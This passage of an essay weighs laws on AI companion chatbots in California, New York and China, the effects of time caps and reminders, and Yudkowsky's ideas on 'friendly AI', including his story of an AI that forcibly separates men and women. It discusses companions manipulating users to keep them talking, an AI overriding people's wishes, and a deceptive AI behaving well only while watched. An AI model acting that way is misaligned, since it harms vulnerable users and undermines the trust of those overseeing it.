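California's first companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have given every user a reminder every three hours and required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use. Legislators dropped both requirements for adults.

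SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets the only fixed cap in the table. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets only a parent with a linked account change the limits, turns off notifications by default and restricts the companion's memory of earlier conversations. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop companions from expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or encouraging emotional reliance. A company can avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child, but the cap then applies to adults too until the company knows they are adults.

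SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's reminder for minors. The National Law Review reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. California therefore appears to require neither the old reminder nor the new cap for minors during the first six months of 2027.

New York's Article 47 requires the broadest of the American reminders. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice goes to AI companion users of any age. The Indian Express reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not claim a personal relationship with a child, offer personal opinions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or use personal details from an earlier session. A child could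 still talk to such a chatbot for six hours, but it would lack much of what makes a chatbot a companion.

Article 48 also covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except tools restricted to customer service or work, so it should apply to general assistants, where most AI companionship seems to happen. But this breadth has a drawback. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

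China's rules limit both time and access. Besides the ban on virtual partners for minors, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other companion, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full translation into Japanese. Companies must offer a mode for minors with time limits, but the rules don't specify their length. The two-hour reminder applies to everyone in the full text, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

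Two of China's other rules may matter more than the reminder. Companies must not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or cause dependence. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving, which would rule out most of the manipulative goodbyes described earlier. China's rules don't forbid virtual partners for adults, so the apps that deleted users' AI boyfriends and girlfriends in July did more than the rules require.

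China's largest fine is about $30,000, although regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. California's prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional violation, or up to $1.5 billion if it affected 100,000 children.

### What would a two-hour cap change?

Character.AI's average user spends around two hours a day on it, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. If that is right, California's cap is about what the average user already spends, so it would mainly restrict heavier users.

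Daily time limits would do little to prevent attachment. In *How Many Hours Does It Take to Make a Friend?* (2018), the communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated that two people need more than 200 hours together to become close friends. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours a day reaches 200 hours in 100 days. With a cap of 33 minutes a day, the teenager would still reach 200 hours in about a year.

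Attachment to a chatbot may take much less time to form than the friendships between people that Hall studied. Participants in Kirk's month-long trial spent at most 3 hours and 20 minutes in total with a chatbot, yet many wanted to say goodbye to it. A teenager could spend that long with a companion in two days without exceeding California's limit.

A cap could still protect time for other people. Suppose Leo, 15, has five free hours each evening and spends four with a companion and one with friends. The cap frees two hours. If he spends one of them with a classmate, by Hall's estimate they could become close friends in a little over 200 days. If he watches videos instead, the cap won't help his friendships. Zhao's participants met others more often without AI, but they were adults who gave up every assistant at once.

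Leo could also switch apps. California's daily limit covers all the companions that one company controls, so he could get six hours a day by using three companies' apps. He might borrow an adult's phone, or the company might misjudge his age, as OpenAI's system did with some minors. Parents can also raise the limit. That is sensible for a housebound child with few other people to talk to, but children with inattentive parents may get less protection as a result.

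A cap also reduces what a company gains from a manipulative reply. In the earlier example, where the developer gave welfare a weight of 15, Reply C scored 150 by keeping a lonely user talking for three hours, while Reply A, which encouraged her to see a friend, scored 50. With a one-hour session limit, C can keep her talking for only 60 minutes and its score falls to 30, so training favours A again.

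The cap helps there because C's advantage came entirely from the second and third hours. But Reply B, the hour-long talk about her loneliness, fits within the limit. If the developer gives welfare a weight of 10 instead of 15, B still scores higher than A, 50 to 40. A company could also replace minutes with another score, such as how many users return the next day. California partly anticipates this by turning off notifications and telling companies to stop companions from suggesting that a child needs to return often.

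Time limits would do least to curb the power of a companion's owner. The AI that out-argued champion debaters needed about 14 minutes per conversation, and eight such conversations fit into two hours. Restricting memory, as California and New York do for minors, seems more useful, since a companion that can't recall a user's divorce or fears has less to exploit. But minors can't vote, and neither state restricts what a companion remembers about an adult whose age the company has checked.

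### Have similar limits worked?

From late 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion Chinese accounts in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). Heavy gaming didn't fall after the restrictions. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

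The study is good evidence that the rules didn't reduce heavy gaming overall, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a legal limit to work on its own. It is weaker evidence that the rules failed with children, because the data covered accounts of all ages and adults' play could have hidden a real fall among children. The games also came from only one part of the market.

When people do keep to a limit, it may help them. Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, randomly assigned 143 American students either to use social media as usual or to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. After three weeks, the students with limits were less lonely and less depressed. They had volunteered for the study and knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Their limit of half an hour a day across three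 apps was also far stricter than California's SB 1119, which allows four times as long on one company's companions.

Time limits could have a better or worse effect on companion users than on social media users. A student who closes Instagram stops seeing other people's parties, which may be a relief, but a lonely student who has to stop talking to a companion loses something that usually makes people feel a little better at the time. The cap could also cut off someone in distress. SB 1119 requires companies to refer suicidal children to a crisis service, but its section on time limits makes no exception for a child who is talking about suicide when the hour runs out.

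An app could let adults set their own limits and delay any increase until the next day, so that the decision doesn't depend on how lonely they feel at midnight. None of the laws in the table requires this for adults. Such limits wouldn't help people who don't think they have a problem, but they would help those who want to stop and find it hard, without restricting anyone else.

### Do reminders that a companion isn't human help?

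Few people will see a reminder that appears after three hours. If Character.AI's average user spends two hours a day on the app, many users will never talk for three hours without a break. Neither SB 243 nor China's rules specify how long a break must be to restart the count, so someone who pauses for dinner might never reach three hours. New York's notice at the start of a conversation will reach many more people, though a company needs to show it only once a day.

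Most users who see the notice will already know the information in it, including some who feel very close to their companion, so it won't correct a mistake for them. It might help someone who is losing track of the difference, such as a teenager who has come to believe that a character loves him, but a person with a firm delusion may not believe it.

There is some evidence that changing a chatbot's whole manner reduces closeness. Adolescents in the study described earlier felt less close to a chatbot that was open about being a machine than to a friendlier one, but the two differed in their whole manner. A legal notice every three hours would leave a companion just as warm the rest of the time.

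Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that these reminders could harm users. Someone who feels that only a chatbot supports them may feel even more alone when told that it isn't a person. People also sometimes confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't gossip or judge, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more. These arguments aren't trial results, but they are plausible enough that legislators shouldn't assume reminders are harmless.

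A company could easily test the effect of reminders by randomly assigning users to see a notice every hour, every three hours or only at the start of the day, then comparing their loneliness, time spent with the companion and contact with friends a few months later. SB 1119 makes companies test their safety features every two years from 2028. Those tests only check whether children and parents can find and use the features, so a reminder could pass without affecting anyone's dependence.

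The wording of a reminder matters too. A company could give the notice New York requires and still have the companion add that it will miss the user. It might be better to show the reminder when the user says goodbye, and have the companion wish them a good evening without asking anything else.

### Keeping young adults away from AI partners

Leventov wanted much stricter limits. He proposed that companies selling AI romance accept new users only if they were over 30 or a psychotherapist had recommended an AI partner, for example because of a disability or severe depression. He would have allowed AI friends, coaches and therapists that didn't flirt, because he thought they could provide most of the same benefits.

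He wanted to act early mainly because the harms of social media became clear only about ten years after it became popular, when it was already hard to regulate. He wanted companies to show through long psychological experiments that AI partners were good for young people before offering them to millions. This is his strongest point, and it doesn't depend on his forecast about births. A company could run such an experiment with a few thousand volunteers before selling the product to the public.

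Many readers objected that adults have a right to choose whom or what they talk to. One had known since about the age of 16 what kind of family they wanted, and resented the idea of a government working against it for 14 years. Another pointed out that many constitutions protect people's freedom to read and hear what they like, and that Leventov had listed the benefits of a ban but hardly any of its costs. Under a ban, some people might stay in bad relationships because they had no other escape from loneliness. Others might have no realistic chance of a human partner and would lose the only substitute available.

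One reader disliked the idea of steering people towards parenthood but still defended regulation. He argued that companies would employ skilled researchers to make AI partners as addictive as possible, so users wouldn't be free even if the companies were left unregulated. A user might be unhappy with an AI partner but unable to leave, because leaving would make them even unhappier for a while.

Both sides have a point, but the reply justifies restricting companies more than restricting users. A rule that stops companions from pleading with users who want to leave makes it easier for those users to do what they choose. Banning a 28-year-old from having an AI partner overrides that person's choice, and should require evidence of serious harm. The month-long trials found no average harm of that size, although they were too short to rule out harm that builds up over years. Restrictions on children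 are easier to justify because the law already limits many of their choices, and the bans in New York and China apply only to people under 18.

Another objection was that Leventov's ban would sacrifice lonely young men for the good of society, since the man in his example would stay frustrated. One reader noted that nobody suggests taking romantic novels and films away from young women, though these may also create unrealistic expectations. He added that banning contraception would raise births too, but almost everyone would find that unacceptable.

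This is a strong objection to a ban whose purpose is to raise the birth rate. Leventov also thought many of the young men would be worse off with an AI partner, and might grieve over it for years after trying to leave. If he was right, the ban would protect them rather than sacrifice them, but he admitted that he was speculating. An age limit would also apply to both men and women and be hardest on those with the fewest alternatives, so the unfairness isn't necessarily between the sexes.

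The exception for people with a therapist's recommendation is also a problem. One commenter put the rate of depression among people aged 12 to 17 at 20%. At that rate, 200 pupils in a school of 1,000 might have grounds to ask for an AI partner, and they would be among the most vulnerable. Unless therapists refused most of them, the exception would give access to the people Leventov most wanted to protect.

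The ban might also miss most AI romance. Leventov aimed it at romance companies, but many people use ChatGPT for romance. Users can also switch services, and a commenter said people left Character.AI for others after it began filtering sexual and romantic conversations around the start of 2023. The company still had more than 20 million users in 2025, according to the California analysis, so a filter doesn't drive everyone away. But the people who leave are probably the ones who care most about romance, and they may move to a less careful company.

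### What happens when a companion suddenly changes

Limits can also hurt people who are already attached to a companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Around the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. People who had talked to the same companion for months found that it now changed the subject or turned them down. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

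In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual after the change. Those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In further studies, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products.

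Mourning doesn't show that the users were better off before, since people also grieve when they leave a bad relationship, and some users may have been happier a year later. But the episode shows that the harm of a limit depends on how it is introduced. The company removed one feature and left the app running, yet some users reacted as if someone had died. In late March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February, much as OpenAI later gave in to users who wanted GPT-4o.

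A government could avoid some of this harm by applying a ban only to new users, as Leventov proposed. Existing users would keep their companions, and the number of users would gradually fall. This works much better before a product becomes popular. If 10 million people already have AI partners, exempting them leaves most of the problem in place for years, while extending the ban to them could distress far more people than Replika did.

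China's rules require companies to notify users before ending a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't. The rules also let users copy their chat histories. Both measures could soften the loss of a companion, but the rules don't specify how much notice companies must give, and they don't require any warning when a companion's personality changes while the service continues.

New York's Article 48 has no special rules for children who already have a companion. If a 16-year-old has talked to the same one every night for a year, then from 1 January 2027 the companion may no longer use what she told it in earlier sessions, ask unprompted how she is feeling, or say that they are friends. The governor signed the bill 65 days before that date, and it does not require the company to tell her about these changes in advance.

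## Would a friendly AI use its resources to provide companionship?

Time limits, reminders and bans restrain companies that might put their own interests ahead of their users'. An AI that really wanted people to flourish wouldn't need these restraints, but it might not choose to be anyone's companion, because it could have better ways to help.

### What Yudkowsky means by "friendly"

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that benefit people and don't harm them. He meant systems able to plan and pursue goals in the real world, including ones far more intelligent than any human, so he ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

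A friendly AI doesn't have to behave like a friend. Yudkowsky wrote that the term describes an AI's outward behaviour and doesn't imply copying human friendship instincts into a machine. An AI that ran a city's traffic lights well could be friendly in this sense without ever chatting to anyone. If talking to a chatbot makes your life worse, it might not be friendly, even if it remembers your birthday and says it loves you.

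His quick summary of what such an AI would aim for includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He intended this for human readers and didn't think it was precise enough to give to a machine. Loneliness is often involuntary pain, so a friendly AI would have a reason to reduce it, but the summary doesn't imply that the AI should do so by keeping people company.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between ends and means with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, whatever either faction believed. Around 2006 he made a similar point about programming an AI to implement communism. Such an AI would be committed to one means of improving society and couldn't reconsider if communism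 turned out badly. An AI built to provide companionship would have the same flaw, because it would go on providing companionship even after discovering that its users needed something else.

### The efficiency argument

One argument is that a friendly AI would provide little companionship. Its resources, such as chips and electricity, are limited, so it would use them where they did the most good. If it keeps a lonely man company this evening, he will need company again tomorrow. If it cures his illness, introduces him to someone he comes to love, or teaches him to get along with his brother, he may benefit for decades.

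The argument holds only if companionship uses resources the AI needs for something else and the alternatives work better. The first condition is easier to test, because we can estimate the resources companionship would use.

### What would companionship for everyone cost?

Suppose an AI exchanges 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day with each of 8 billion people. That is roughly 15,000 English words per person, which take about an hour to read. The total is 160 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $16 million a day, or about $5.8 billion a year, which is 73 cents per person per year.

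Suppose that every $5,000 spent on curing disease saves someone who then lives another 40 years. The same $5,000 would buy a year of companionship for about 6,850 people. Forty years divided among that many people is about two days each, so companionship would be the better use of the money if a year of it were worth more to a typical user than two extra days of life.

The $5,000 is only an illustration. Companies charge very different prices for different models, so the table shows how the answer changes with the price.

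| Price per million tokens | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Yearly cost per person | Extra life the same money could buy per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5.8 billion | $0.73 | 2 days |
| $1 | $58 billion | $7.30 | 21 days |
| $10 | $584 billion | $73 | 213 days |

At the lowest estimate of how much life people would give up for companionship, many lonely people would probably think it was worth it. At the highest, hardly anyone would give up seven months of life for a year of chatting. A friendly AI could also offer companionship only to people who would otherwise be alone, which would use far fewer resources in total and do more good per person.

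These figures may be too low even for text. A chatbot generally needs the whole conversation so far each time it replies. If the 20,000 tokens consist of 100 equal exchanges, reprocessing the conversation for each reply would take about a million tokens a day, 50 times as many. Developers can avoid much of this by storing the results of earlier processing, but a companion that also remembers years of conversations would need still more computation.

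Voice and video cost far more than text, and robot bodies would cost even more. If a robot partner cost $10,000 and lasted ten years, giving one to everybody would cost $8 trillion a year, almost 1,400 times the lowest estimate for text. So scarcity is a much better argument against giving everyone an ideal physical partner than against giving them a chatbot. A very capable AI might eventually make robots cheap too, and then it could cure diseases and provide partners at the same time.

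The efficiency argument is more convincing when it is about users' time than when it is about chips, because even an AI with unlimited computers couldn't give people more than 24 hours in a day. If everyone spends an hour a day with a companion, those 8 billion daily hours, valued at $1 each, are worth $2.9 trillion a year, 500 times the cheapest computing bill. A widower who would otherwise have watched television he didn't enjoy loses nothing by spending the hour with a companion, but a teenager who would have spent it with a friend may lose a lot.

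### Nudges, matchmaking and advice

Yudkowsky proposes making human relationships work better instead of creating artificial partners. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* he bets that "a few psychological nudges" to how men and women behave or what they want could remove 90% of the needless frustration in relationships for much of the population. People would still love someone who wasn't designed for them, so he thinks romance would stay as complex and interesting as it is now.

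In the comments he imagines idealised representatives of men and women negotiating the changes to human nature. Men would get better at understanding what women are thinking, which he thinks women want more than men do. In return, the men's side would ask to close the gap in sexual desire, more by raising women's desire than by lowering men's. He would want any changes to be small and gradual, at least at first.

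The 90% figure is a guess. Nudging a husband to notice when his wife is upset resembles ordinary advice, and in experiments, short coaching sessions have already improved how people comfort strangers. Changing how much sex someone wants is much more invasive. One commenter asked what would happen to people who refused. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had been horrified by his friend's plan to edit away boredom, yet was willing to bet on editing everyone's brain a little.

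A commenter who disliked the idea of artificial lovers suggested that anyone able to create them could also create a "Dating Advice AI". Someone else doubted that advice would be enough, and commenters were more receptive to a "Matchmaking AI" that would be more human than today's dating sites. Good matchmaking could plausibly help a lot, because people choose partners from the few they happen to meet. If your best match is one person among 10 million and you know 200 of them, the chance that you have already met is 1 in 50,000. But you may not need the best match. One reader argued in a related discussion that several people might make you equally happy, and that a relationship often improves with time, so one with a stranger who suits you slightly better on paper may never become as good as the one you have.

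Matchmaking also can't remove differences between men and women as groups. Suppose three men want sex two, four and six times a week, and three women want it one, two and three times. If the AI pairs the man who wants it most with the woman who wants it least, and so on, the differences within couples add up to 8. If it pairs the man who wants it most with the woman who wants it most, and so on, they add up to 6. No pairing can do better, because the men want sex 12 times in total and the women 6. But if each man wanted it once less a week and each woman once more, the second way of pairing them would reduce the total to 2. This is why Yudkowsky thinks people need nudges as well as better matches.

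All these alternatives could save both computing and users' time. Matchmaking might take a few long conversations, and the couple could then be together for 50 years. But even good matching would leave some people without a partner, and a bedridden man of 90 may want someone to talk to this afternoon more than an introduction. A friendly AI that compared all its options would probably provide some companionship and would want most people not to depend on it.

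Companionship could also help teach people to get along. Another commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* suggested that early artificial partners could help men learn to relate to women, and thought such partners would be much easier to design than perfect ones. This would work only if the skills carried over to human relationships.

### An almost friendly AI that chose companionship

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published a short story about an AI that does the opposite of what the efficiency argument predicts. Its programmer wanted people to be happy and thought this wish included every other worthwhile wish. He taught the AI that love matters more than possessions, made it unwilling to lie or tamper with human minds, and gave it 107 precautions to follow. The AI then became enormously powerful over about three hours.

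A married man called Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars, next to the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. The AI appears as a withered old figure and explains that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because they differ too much in what they want and what they are. It won't alter their minds to fix this. Instead, it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else far away, and created ideal partners for both. Stephen won't see his wife or daughter for decades. The AI has also stopped him ageing, made his body heal itself, and made deadly violence impossible.

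The woman is a conscious person who was born five minutes earlier and is horrified by what the AI has done. Stephen tells the AI that he doesn't want any of this. It answers that it could already predict every argument he would make. It also knows that people wouldn't have wanted such an AI if they had understood the consequences, but says its programmer didn't make it care. One of the 107 precautions requires it to die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. The figure has reached 89.8%, and a moment later the AI vanishes, though its changes to the world remain.

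The AI's choice is reasonable given its goal and rules. It can't use the more invasive kind of nudge, changing what people want, because it is banned from tampering with minds. It thinks even the happiest human couples fall short of what is possible, so matchmaking is second best. Its resources are practically unlimited, so it doesn't need to economize. If only happiness counts, ideal companions may be the best option left. The efficiency argument therefore depends on the AI's goal as well as its resources. An AI that also cared about coercion, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 summary, couldn't have taken Stephen from his family against his will.

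Adding a 108th precaution might not solve the problem. A rule against separating married couples would have saved Stephen's marriage, but the AI could still have separated him from his sister and his female friends. Yudkowsky thought a perfect friendly AI shouldn't need instructions for every situation, and ideally would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The AI in the story understands what people would want but has no reason to act on it.

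### Readers who liked the failed utopia

Many readers thought this world sounded good, though Yudkowsky's title calls it a failed utopia. They pointed out that nobody would age or be murdered, everyone would have a loving partner, and men and women could meet again in a few decades if they still wanted to. One called it an "epic improvement" on the present and on almost every other utopia they had read about. Another thought only people with happy marriages would lose much. A later online post, *my favorite depiction of utopia*, lists the story among utopian "or utopia-adjacent" worlds.

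Others thought the losses went far beyond marriage, since people would also lose parents, children and friends of the other sex. One reader said splitting science fiction fandom in two would badly damage a community that made her happy. Another found the promise of a reunion the most frightening part, because by the time people had rebuilt spaceships, they would be too happy to want to reunite. If so, the AI would have changed what people valued by changing who they lived with, without directly altering their brains.

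Yudkowsky found the approval "a bit shocking". He wondered whether readers were just being contrary and would have criticised the same world if he had called it a success, and whether women would be as pleased with a version of the story about Stephen's wife. But he admitted that he would probably press a button to swap the real world for this one, because people were dying every day and the change would give humanity more time to build a better AI. He added that such an outcome was unlikely, since most programmers who made mistakes this serious would get everyone killed.

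Yudkowsky and his readers disagreed less than it seemed. Most of those who defended the story's world were comparing it with the present or with human extinction, while the efficiency argument is about the best use of an AI's resources. One reader suggested that people accept an outcome once it is good enough in the ways they care about and stop looking for the best one. But a world can be much better than ours and still be a terrible use of almost unlimited power. For example, the AI could have ended ageing and violence and left Stephen at home with his family.

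Much of what readers liked also had nothing to do with companions. To judge the partners themselves, you would have to imagine that everyone already had health and safety, and ask whether they would also want to replace the people they love with ideal strangers.

A reader later proposed a variation in which the AI doesn't create anyone but forcibly breaks up every couple and assigns each person a human partner who will make them happier. If this seems almost as bad as the original, then much of what is wrong with the original is the coercion, and a friendly AI could still offer artificial partners to people who freely chose them.

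### What would devotion to companionship reveal?

If a very capable AI spent most of its effort on companionship, that would be some evidence that it had the wrong goals. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to want people to flourish or to want only their approval, and that the first kind would make companionship its main work 10% of the time and the second kind 60% of the time. If the AI does make companionship its main work, the chance that it wants people to flourish falls from 50% to about 14% (0.1 ÷ 0.7). These percentages are made up, but the conclusion holds whenever an AI with bad goals is more likely to choose this work than one with good goals.

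We learn much less about whether an AI is friendly from seeing it offer companionship. If 90% of friendly AIs and 95% of approval-seeking ones would talk to lonely people who asked, seeing an AI do so would hardly change your estimate that it is friendly. Yudkowsky says a perfectly friendly AI asked to control traffic would do whatever is friendly for a traffic controller. The same should apply to an AI asked to be a companion. Refusing everyone for the sake of efficiency could also be unfriendly, since people's wishes about their own lives matter too.

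We would learn more from what the AI does when a user stops needing it. Suppose a woman who has talked to it every night for a year meets someone and begins to forget about it. A friendly AI should be pleased, or at least do nothing to stop her. An AI that wanted her approval or attention would have a reason to cast doubt on the new relationship. But a deceptive AI might behave well while anyone was watching, so even this test couldn't prove its goals were good.

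An AI might also have bad goals and no interest in companionship. The AI in the story could have used drugs to make people happy if its programmer hadn't steered it away from doing so. If an AI cured diseases instead of chatting, that wouldn't prove it was friendly, because an unfriendly AI could also cure diseases to win trust.

### Companies choose today's companions

We can't infer much from this about the goals of present companions, because they didn't choose their work. A company decided to sell companionship, trained a model for it and put it in an app. Companion apps therefore aren't evidence that an AI preferred companionship to curing disease. Nor can we assume that a companion is safe on the grounds that a friendly AI would only do this work if it helped people.

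The company also weighs different things than a friendly AI would. At the prices in the table, a year of text companionship costs between 73 cents and $73 per user, while a $10 monthly subscription brings in $120 a year. Text companionship can be profitable at any of these prices if the company's other costs are low enough. The user's time may be the largest loss, but it doesn't reduce the company's profit. The company may count an hour the user would have spent with a friend as engagement, whereas a friendly AI would count it as a loss.

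Companies could still decide to act more like a friendly AI would. Their models might even generate this recommendation if prompted, since their training data includes plenty of good advice about friendship. But that output doesn't change what a company sells or which replies the company rewards in training.
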